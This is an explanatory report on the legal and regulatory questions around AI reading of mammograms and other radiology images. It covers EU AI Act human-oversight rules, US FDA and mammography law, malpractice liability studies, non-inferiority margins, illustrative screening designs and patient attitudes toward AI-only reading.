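A screening programme needs legal permission to leave some mammograms unread by a human, even if it starts with those the AI scores lowest. Someone will also have to be responsible for the cancers the AI misses. The European Union's AI law requires human oversight. The United States has no equivalent law, but federal rules govern who may interpret a mammogram.

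### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI. Medical AI is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale, which covers most diagnostic imaging software, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. MDCG (2025), a set of non-binding answers endorsed by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, lists some exceptions, including software that a hospital makes for its own use under the EU's device rules. A European hospital that built its own report-drafting tool, as Northwestern did in Chicago, might therefore not have to meet Article 14.

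The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
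- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The duty on automation bias is weak. A manufacturer has to help people stay aware of the bias, but nobody has to show that those people resist it. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors misled doctors even though they had taken a 20-hour course on AI. MDCG treats human oversight as one way to control risk. It ranks safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and finally information for the user, which includes warnings about automation bias.

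The power to intervene also has limits. For example, MDCG says the design of a highly autonomous surgical robot should not let a person interrupt critical parts of an operation if that would put the patient at risk.

### Whether Article 14 requires review of each case

Vara reads the Act as requiring a human "on the loop". The best support for this reading is Article 14's special rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. At least two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The EU's lawmakers evidently knew how to require review of every result, and they did so only there. Nothing else in the article mentions confirming each result, which weakens the objection that the rule merely raises the number of reviewers from one to two.

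Article 14 also ties the oversight measures to the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, which suggests that it does not require individual approval of every result. The EU's earlier ethics guidelines recognised both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight, according to In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*.

The power to override an output "in any particular situation" is the best argument against Vara's reading. If no one opens a woman's mammogram, no one can reverse the AI's result before her all-clear letter goes out. Because the oversight required depends on risk, a court might also decide that a missed cancer is serious enough to require a human reader for every image. MDCG says designers should allow human intervention in critical decisions, but doesn't say whether an all-clear in screening is one.

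Vara is probably right that supervision of the system can satisfy Article 14, but it overstates the point when it says that the Act requires a human on the loop. A clinician who reviews every case would also satisfy the article. Vara's monitoring software, ATMON, isn't enough on its own, because Article 14 requires oversight by people. It may help them, but a hospital would still have to name them, train them and give them authority to act on what it shows.

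### When the duty begins

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not yet bind makers of medical devices. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending regulation, published on 24 July 2026, postponed the date for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. High-risk AI in fields such as employment and education must comply from 2 December 2027. The Next Web noticed that one of Vara's announcements described human oversight as a current requirement of the Act and the other described it as a future one.

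Some products may be exempt from the duty even after August 2028. A manufacturer that lawfully put a model on the market before that date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly, according to Cuatrecasas. The software that Vara certified in 2026 could qualify in principle, but imaging AI seldom stays the same for long. Vara's models went through three updates during PRAIM's 20 months, and it is not obvious which updates of that kind would count as significant.

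The rules may change again before 2028. The European Parliament wanted to move medical devices out of the group to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, but the final compromise kept them in it. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent, Taylor Wessing reports. Until then, manufacturers must follow the existing device rules, which already require them to manage risks throughout a product's life. MDCG notes that those rules don't explicitly address AI-specific risks.

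### Certificates, screening rules and payment

Before a hospital can use AI in a new way, the product needs authorisation for that use, the rules of the profession or screening programme have to allow it, and someone has to pay for it. Vendors' announcements can give the impression that authorisation alone is enough. The table applies these three requirements to mammograms that AI reports as normal and no clinician reads.

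| Permission | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Product authorisation | Vara has had a CE certificate since September 2026 | No product seems to have FDA authorisation for this use |
| Programme or professional rules | National guidelines decide; the NHS programme requires two human readers | Federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram |
| Payment | The health service or insurer has to fund the software | Insurers decide separately from the FDA |

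In Europe, the standard of care is for two radiologists to read each mammogram, according to MedTech Dive. Kelly and colleagues report that the NHS programme requires both readers to be human, so a British screening service could not use AI as even one of the two without a change to national guidelines. Removing both human readers for normal mammograms would require a larger change.

The computer system would need changes too. When Kelly and colleagues ran their study, the national screening software could not automatically record an AI's result. It also required a reason for each recall, which Google's AI does not supply. A service would also need a way to call in a second human for examinations the AI can't process.

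Payment can lag years behind a product's authorisation. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for diabetic eye screening in 2018, but American doctors did not get a billing code for autonomous eye screening until 2021. Even a code doesn't guarantee payment. *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), a company announcement from November, lists codes that hospitals can use to report two kinds of AI analysis of chest CT scans to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, but adds that coverage and billing requirements still apply. An insurer that pays a physician to interpret an image also has to decide what to pay when no physician does.

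### The American position in late 2026

In their 2020 letter to the FDA, the American College of Radiology and RSNA argued that autonomous software should first be as safe as the physicians it replaces. Their standard of safety included using the available context about a patient and noticing findings nobody had asked about. They thought this was "a long way off", AuntMinnie reported, and wanted stricter testing and surveillance throughout a product's life. The point about unexpected findings is weaker for a test with one narrow purpose, such as diabetic eye screening.

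The FDA has not ruled out autonomous AI, as its decision on IDx-DR shows, but in April 2026 it turned down a request to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review. In that review, a manufacturer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency wrote that a physician reading a screening mammogram can't definitively tell a correct AI alert from a false one without a biopsy. It added that the patient's true condition may not be known until after the software has led to a misdiagnosis.

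This reasoning also weakens the usual argument for having a human in the loop. If physicians can't reliably recognise the software's errors, their review can't replace testing the product before sale. This doesn't mean the software would be safer without their review, and the FDA did not claim that it would.

The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision-support software is looser for some products that don't analyse images. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* gives the example of software that predicts a patient's risk from information such as blood pressure and a blood test. Lotter, an expert quoted in the article, said the FDA would previously have regulated such predictions, and warned that a clinician could fail to catch a wrong recommendation. For products the FDA doesn't review, the clinician may be the only check on each result.

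#### Whether all cleared AI still needs a human

Perrone (2024), in *Will AI replace doctors who read X-rays*, wrote that every program the FDA had cleared required a human in the loop. This was true of radiology, and still seems to be, but it was wrong for medicine as a whole, because IDx-DR had been giving results without a clinician since 2018.

Oxipit was applying to the FDA in 2024, but there is no sign that the agency has since authorised ChestLink to report X-rays by itself. The newer products described here keep a physician involved. Aidoc's First Read writes preliminary report text, and its Breakthrough designation doesn't permit Aidoc to sell it. Qure.ai's newly cleared software for lung nodules assists physicians, and the company says clinicians oversee every step. These two products don't rule out an exception among the many radiology programs on the market, but the first American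 authorisation for autonomous X-ray or mammogram reading would be hard to miss.

#### The federal mammography rules

Mammography has an extra legal barrier to autonomous reporting. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act and the FDA's regulations, a physician with specified training must interpret each mammogram, and the report must name that physician. Only one physician is required, so the United States has no equivalent of the NHS rule on double reading. But FDA authorisation of an autonomous product would probably not be enough to let a hospital report mammograms without a physician reading them, because the Act itself requires one.

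Mitchell Katz's plan for New York's public hospitals would probably need a change in federal law as well as a suitable AI product. The plan could also make it harder for radiologists to stay qualified, because the regulations require them to interpret at least 960 mammograms every two years. A radiologist who now reads 2,000 in that time would read only 800 if AI read 60% of them.

### Liability for a missed finding

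In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to show that the doctor failed to provide the care expected of a competent colleague, and that this caused harm. Christoph Wald, an official of the American College of Radiology, said that the radiologist is liable for AI-assisted reading, not the AI company, because a licensed physician has to approve the AI's findings. Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* reports his view and adds that this could change if autonomous products enter the American market. A patient can also sue a manufacturer over a defective product, so Wald's account is a simplification, but approving the findings makes the radiologist the obvious target.

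#### What mock jurors thought

In a 2025 study in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects jurors' view of a radiologist who misses disease. They recruited 1,334 American adults online. About half read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and the rest read about one sued for missing a cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the story, which differed only in the details about AI. Participants then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who thought the radiologist had not, which the researchers counted as siding with the patient.

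| What the story said about AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were much harsher on a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI flag. The share siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher than in the version without AI for the bleed, and 14 points higher for the cancer. When the AI had also missed the disease, the share was slightly lower than without AI, but the difference could be due to chance. A radiologist therefore can't count on much protection from having agreed with software that turns out to be wrong.

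In the brain-bleed case, telling jurors that half of the AI's flags are false removed the penalty for rejecting a flag. In the cancer case, the effect was small enough to be due to chance. A hospital that knows its software's false-alarm rate could therefore help its radiologists in court, but perhaps not in every kind of case.

Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may also affect whether a radiologist is held liable. In a second experiment, published in 2026, Bernstein's group compared two radiologists who had missed a brain bleed that the AI flagged. About three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result available, compared with just over half when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. Recording a first reading without AI, one of the suggested remedies for automation bias,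 may therefore also protect the radiologist legally.

These percentages don't predict verdicts. The participants read a short description of a case, without expert witnesses, cross-examination or discussion with other jurors. They also knew that the patient had the disease. A radiologist at work sees a flag that may well be false. PRAIM's radiologists dismissed 1,156 safety-net alerts without knowing which of the women, if any, had cancer, and each dismissal left a record that a patient's lawyer could later use.

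#### Following the AI as the safer legal choice

Both of Bernstein's experiments concerned missed disease, so they don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed an AI's false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a biopsy. In a 2021 experiment on treatment decisions, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient was harmed. Physicians who accepted advice to give standard care faced less blame than those who rejected it. When the AI advised unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce blame.

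The law thus gives a clinician reasons to agree with the AI that have little to do with whether it is right. Wrongly rejecting a flag makes her look worse than if she had never had the software, while accepting a false one leads to an unnecessary scan but is less likely to result in a lawsuit. Some radiologists in the brain-aneurysm study described this pressure. A hospital that relies on clinicians to overrule bad flags should therefore expect them to reject too few.

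Perrone describes another response, in which radiologists check every AI result thoroughly in case someone holds them responsible for an error. That is safer for patients, but it would probably use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

#### The manufacturer of an autonomous product

If an AI system issues a result that no clinician reviews, a patient can't blame a radiologist for misreading the image. She might instead sue the manufacturer for a defective product, or the hospital for choosing, configuring or supervising the system badly. The maker of IDx-DR voluntarily accepts liability for its software's results, but this doesn't establish a general rule.

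European liability law is becoming more favourable to patients. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. When a case is technically very complex, a court can also presume that the product was defective if the patient shows that it probably was.

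But a missed cancer does not by itself prove a defect. In its main trial, IDx-DR detected 87% of people with more than mild retinopathy, so its maker told the FDA to expect misses. A patient whose disease it missed could have received a product that worked as described. She would have a stronger case if the clinic had used the wrong camera, or if an update had made the software less accurate. A radiologist isn't negligent every time she misses a tumour either, so shifting liability from the clinician to the manufacturer changes whom the patient sues but doesn't guarantee compensation.

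### Whether a signature makes someone accountable

The best argument for requiring a signature is that it prevents the hospital, the vendor and the clinician from each blaming the others. One named person must explain the decision to the patient, and her profession can discipline her. A radiologist responsible for the outcome also has a reason to object to bad software before it harms anyone. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Perrone that a radiologist must make the final diagnosis, because a cancer missed by an algorithm would damage trust in the caregiver.

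One objection to clinician sign-off is that it can blame someone who had no real chance to prevent the error. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Walter, an expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complained that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea", as if having someone look at the output removed the need to worry about the AI.

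The strength of the objection depends on what the signer could have done. A radiologist who has the full image, enough time and the authority to disagree can prevent many errors, even if software makes some of them harder to notice. She should answer for a large tumour she failed to look for. The case for holding her responsible is weaker if her hospital expects her to sign a draft every 20 seconds, or if she can see only the answers that an AI collected from a patient. Chad McClennan, who runs an ultrasound-AI company, told Perrone that his company's advice to radiologists is "Let the machine look at it, you (review and) sign the report". If the review is as brief as that sounds, the signature mainly identifies who can be sued for an error.

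A clinician's signature serves some purposes of accountability better than others. A patient who needs compensation can get it from a hospital, an insurer or a manufacturer. Punishing a radiologist deters carelessness only if more care would have changed the result. If a badly chosen threshold or a scanner update caused the error, the people who could have prevented it were those who set the threshold or failed to check it. A patient who wants an explanation may also learn more from them than from a radiologist who saw one image.

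It would be fairer to make each party responsible for what it controls. The radiologist would answer for her own reading, the hospital for reading times, thresholds and monitoring, and the manufacturer for the software's performance and updates. Suing would be harder for a patient than when a single signature identifies who is responsible, because she might first have to find out which part failed. The hospital could solve much of that problem by compensating her first and recovering the money from the manufacturer if the software failed.

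On-the-loop systems could make the named supervisor a new scapegoat. At a typical PRAIM site, the AI could miss twice as many cancers without anyone being able to tell from a year's results. A supervisor should therefore not be blamed for an individual missed cancer, any more than a radiologist who never saw the image. She could fairly be blamed for ignoring an alarm, or for letting the AI continue after a scanner update without checking the threshold.

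## What counts as safe enough

A hospital has to decide how many missed cancers count as a failure before it can hold anyone responsible for a failing system. People who disagree about oversight often accept the same trial results but judge them by different standards. They may require an AI design to be no worse than current practice, no worse than the best human practice, free of serious misses that a competent clinician would have caught, or better than the care available to patients.

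### Four standards

The argument for comparing AI with current practice is that patients as a group lose nothing if results stay the same, and the programme can use the saved time for something else. MASAI met this standard for interval cancers. But a design can match current practice on missed cases and not on false alarms, or the reverse. In a Spanish study published in March 2026, radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms because the AI excluded the low-risk ones. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by almost as much. The design therefore met the standard for detection but failed its non-inferiority test on recalls.

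The argument for comparing AI with the best human practice is that patients of an excellent radiologist could lose out if their hospital switched to AI that only matches an average one. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so it would meet a standard based on typical radiologists, though not one based on the best. But most patients don't get the best radiologist, and requiring AI to match the best could deny them software that is better than the radiologist they have.

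A system can perform well on average and still miss a woman's cancer that an ordinary reader would have found. A ban on serious avoidable misses would protect her, and it resembles the test courts apply in negligence cases, but the ScreenTrustCAD results show how hard it would be to meet. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that two radiologists and the AI together found 269 cancers, one radiologist plus AI found 261, and two radiologists alone, the current practice, found 250. One radiologist plus AI missed eight cancers that the other radiologist had flagged, and two radiologists missed 19 that the AI had flagged. A strict ban would therefore rule out every affordable design, including current practice, so a limit on the number of serious misses is more workable.

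The case for comparing AI with the available care is clearest where patients would otherwise have no test. IDx-DR missed about one in eight people with more than mild retinopathy in its main trial, so it would fail a standard that allowed no avoidable misses. It could still easily beat the available care in a group like the ACCESS controls, most of whom had no eye examination. However, a hospital could make its AI look better by not replacing radiologists who leave, so the fair comparison is with the care the hospital could reasonably provide.

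### How much worse "no worse" can be

No trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, so researchers running a non-inferiority trial like MASAI decide in advance how much worse the new method's results may be. The new method passes if the confidence interval excludes any result worse than this margin. MASAI's researchers set theirs by weighing interval cancers against workload, according to the registry entry reproduced by MedPath. The margin is a judgment about how many extra interval cancers the saved work would justify. That number can't be derived from statistics, and women who come for screening might choose a different one.

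MASAI's control group had 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women. A 20% relative margin allows up to 35 more. The upper limit of the trial's confidence interval was about 32 more.

Losses can also add up when a programme reuses the same margin. If it adopted a method that was 20% worse, and then another that was 20% worse than that, the total would rise to 253, or 77 more than at the start. A programme that moves from two readers to one reader with AI, and later to leaving normal cases unread, should therefore keep comparing its results with those of the original two readers.

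Other studies use an absolute margin. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* uses five percentage points and gives the example of specificity falling from 92% to 87%, which would raise the share of healthy women with a false alarm from 8% to 13%. Kelly and colleagues also used a five-point margin. Their first human reader had a specificity of 95.2%, so the AI could have nearly doubled the false alarms and still passed. Its specificity was less than one point below the reader's.

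#### Why a rare harm needs a large trial

The precision of a trial depends mainly on the number of bad outcomes. MASAI had more than 100,000 participants but only 175 interval cancers. The trial met its own criterion for success because the AI group had fewer of these cancers than the other group. If the two groups had had equal numbers, the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio would have been about 1.34, and the trial would not have met that criterion.

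At the interval cancer rate in MASAI's control group, such a trial would need roughly 270,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase in interval cancers, if the two methods were truly equal. For the same chance of ruling out a 10% increase, it would need nearly a million in each group. Trials of this size are possible within national screening programmes. The University of Oxford's AgeX trial randomly allocated about 4.5 million women in England to be invited to one extra screening or not.

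### Harm that an average can hide

Suppose two human readers find 44 of 60 cancers, and a new design with AI finds 46. Six of the 60 women with cancer belong to an ethnic minority, and the readers might find four of those six cancers while the new design finds only two. Overall detection would improve, but missed cancers in the minority would double from two to four.

Trials seldom have enough cancers to detect whether an AI performs worse for particular groups of women. Kelly and colleagues found no notable differences between groups, but the AI's sensitivity failed the five-point test in two of them. Among women from the most deprived areas, the AI's sensitivity was seven points higher than the first reader's, but the confidence interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. Among women of mixed ethnicity, it was 4.8 points lower. That group had 1,132 women and probably about 20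 cancers, so the gap amounts to roughly one cancer. Neither result is good evidence of harm, but the overall result can't rule out harm to these women.

A group can also benefit from AI and still have much worse results than average. In MASAI, sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The average with AI was 80.5%. A programme that left examinations unread based on that average would overestimate how well the AI-supported method works for these women.

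The total number of misses also doesn't measure how dangerous they are. In the Danish chest X-ray study, the AI's misses were more severe on average than the radiologists'. In the simulation by Kelly and colleagues, replacing the second reader with AI caught 231 additional cancers, 215 of them high-risk, but missed 40 others, 35 of them high-risk. This is a large net improvement, but 35 women with high-risk cancers would have been better off with two human readers. The change in severity was reassuring in MASAI, where Gommers and colleagues counted 38 interval cancers larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced in the AI group and 48 in the control group, although they did not test that difference.

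### Four designs for 10,000 examinations

The figures in this example illustrate how the designs compare under stated assumptions. They are not predictions of any real programme's results.

- Of 10,000 women screened, 60 have a cancer that doctors find at the screen or before the next one.
- Two human readers find 44 of the cancers and recall 150 healthy women, which is close to the rates in MASAI's control group.
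- The AI flags 48 of the cancers and 600 healthy women. This is 6.5% of all women, the same share as in the study by Kelly and colleagues.
- A single reader with AI recalls 42 of the 48 women whose cancers the AI flagged and wrongly dismisses the other six. She also finds a third of the 12 cancers the AI missed. She recalls 150 healthy women.
- In the unread-normals design, the AI reports the 5,000 lowest-scoring examinations as normal. Six of the 12 cancers it missed are among them. One reader with AI reads the other 5,000 as accurately as before and recalls 130 healthy women.
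- AI alone recalls everyone it flags.
- The number of human readings excludes arbitration.

| Design | Missed cancers | False recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 16 | 150 | 20,000 |
| One reader with AI | 14 | 150 | 10,000 |
| Unread normals | 16 | 130 | 5,000 |
| AI alone | 12 | 600 | 0 |

No design is best on every measure. AI alone misses the fewest cancers, but compared with one reader using AI, it recalls 225 more healthy women for each additional cancer it finds. Raising its threshold for recall would reduce false recalls but increase misses. Leaving the exams that AI labels normal unread results in as many missed cancers as using two human readers, with a quarter of the readings. That design would still violate a strict ban on avoidable misses, because a reader would have found two of the six cancers in the unread half.

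The ranking depends heavily on the assumption that the reader catches a third of the AI's misses. At that rate, by the joint-miss formula, eight of the 60 cancers would be missed by both the AI and the reader. The next table shows the total missed at other rates.

| Reader's chance of catching a cancer the AI missed | Two human readers | One reader with AI | Unread normals | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
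| None | 16 | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| One in three | 16 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| One in two | 16 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Two in three | 16 | 10 | 14 | 12 |

One reader with AI misses fewer cancers than two human readers only if she catches more than one in six of the AI's misses, and fewer than AI alone only if she catches more than half. In the British eye-tracking study, readers caught 71% of the AI's misses without prompts and 39% with them. One reader with AI would miss the fewest cancers of the four designs at the 71% rate but more than AI alone at the 39% rate, so automation bias as large as that study measured is enough to change the ranking.

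The example probably overstates how many additional cancers would be missed by leaving AI-normal examinations unread, because cancers with very low AI scores are also difficult for people to see. In the Norwegian data of Hovda and colleagues, radiologists found only about 15% of the cancers in the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations. At that rate, a reader would find about one of the six unread cancers in the example instead of two. Another Norwegian study, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, found only 15 of 688 screen-detected cancers (2.2%) in the lowest-scoring 55% of examinations. In the example, the unread half contains two of the 46 cancers (about 4%) that one reader with AI would find.

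A programme could also use the saved time to have a second person read the flagged and doubtful half. That would bring the total to 10,000 readings, the same as if one person read every examination. The first reader misses ten cancers in that half. If the second reader caught three of them, the programme would miss 13 cancers, compared with 14 if one reader with AI read every examination. Two readers would probably also raise more false alarms for the arbitrators.

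### Whether people hold AI to a stricter standard

On the day a Copenhagen hospital introduced software that grades knee osteoarthritis, it misclassified the first patient, and staff had to consider how much error they would accept. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, report an informal poll of 44 members of the radiology department. On average, they would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers and 6.8% from AI. Earlier research had found error rates of 10% to 14% for people on this task and 13% for the software. The staff therefore wanted the AI to be more accurate than either people or the software had been in that research.

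Many clinicians elsewhere also want AI to be better than they are. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% of the eye, skin and imaging specialists surveyed said AI for disease screening should outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% said the same of AI that supports a specialist's diagnosis. The second share may be higher, even though a specialist will check the software's work, because specialists see little point in advice from a tool that is no better than they are.

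In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than AI for missing a cancer. They thought human error was understandable but expected technology to work. Two gave the more specific reason that AI might repeat the same mistake across many women.

But patients don't always apply a double standard. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* asked people with an eye disease to rank combinations of features. They cared much more about the error rate and whether there was a second check than about whether a human or an AI made the decision, and they hardly minded whether the checker was human. Some of them wrote that AI should not be used at all, so people may answer a general question about AI differently from one that makes them weigh it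 against accuracy.

#### Acceptance of AI-only reading

Recent surveys show that patients strongly oppose having no human reader. Singh, Crean and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 1,534 patients at an Irish breast clinic in 2024. Only 10.4% agreed to AI as the sole reader of their mammogram and 66.9% disagreed, while 61% agreed to a radiologist and AI together. 66.1% would prefer a radiologist even if AI were more accurate. Half the patients surveyed had come about a symptom, so they may have been more anxious than women at a routine screen.

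Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, measured how strong such preferences are. They asked 802 Australians eligible for screening to choose between pairs of imaginary programmes that differed in the role of AI, its accuracy, its owner and the waiting time for results. Participants wanted their results 10 days sooner to accept AI in place of one reader, 21 days sooner if specialists did not examine very-low-risk images, and 39 days sooner if AI read everything. Results currently take 14 days, so faster results alone could not make up for the last two changes.

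The average combines three groups with sharply different preferences. About 40% of participants cared most about accuracy and had no significant objection to AI working alone. Another 42% strongly disliked having AI replace people. The remaining 18% objected to every role for AI and cared a great deal about who owned it.

Attitudes also differ between countries. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* describes a Swedish study that found strong support for fully autonomous reading, and studies from the UK, the Netherlands and Italy that found less. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* reports that most women of screening age there want radiologists to read mammograms without any AI assistance.

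These preferences affect safety if they lead women to stop attending screening. Pearce and colleagues predicted that 5.3% fewer previous participants would attend if AI replaced one reader than if AI assisted both readers. In the illustrative example, a fall of that size would reduce the cancers found by one reader with AI from 46 to between 43 and 44, which would cancel the gain over two human readers. The often-quoted 22% fall in participation is the difference between AI at its assumed current accuracy and AI more accurate than every radiologist. It does not describe the effect of AI-only reading.

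Stated intentions may exaggerate the effect. De Vries and colleagues report that only 93 of 17,421 women opted out of the GEMINI study in Aberdeen. But every woman in that study still had two human readers, so the low opt-out rate is weak evidence of how women would react to having no human reader.

#### Whether the standard should be stricter

There are good reasons to require more evidence for AI than for a new radiologist. A faulty update can affect every hospital that uses the product, whereas a radiologist's mistakes affect only her own patients. Lenskjold and colleagues add that most authorised software can't learn from its errors, so it gives the same answer to the same image on day 100 as on day one. These are arguments for larger trials, subgroup checks and close monitoring.

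They are weaker arguments for a lower limit on errors. If one reader with AI misses two fewer cancers per 10,000 women than two human readers, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would miss 20 more cancers each year it waited for better software. Lenskjold and colleagues also conclude that AI need not have a lower error limit if it maintains reasonable standards and helps understaffed departments.

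Patients can still reasonably prefer a human reader, even a less accurate one, and a programme could let them choose. If two-thirds of the women with unread examinations in the example asked for a human reading, the number of readings would rise from 5,000 to about 8,300, which is fewer than the 10,000 needed to read every examination once.
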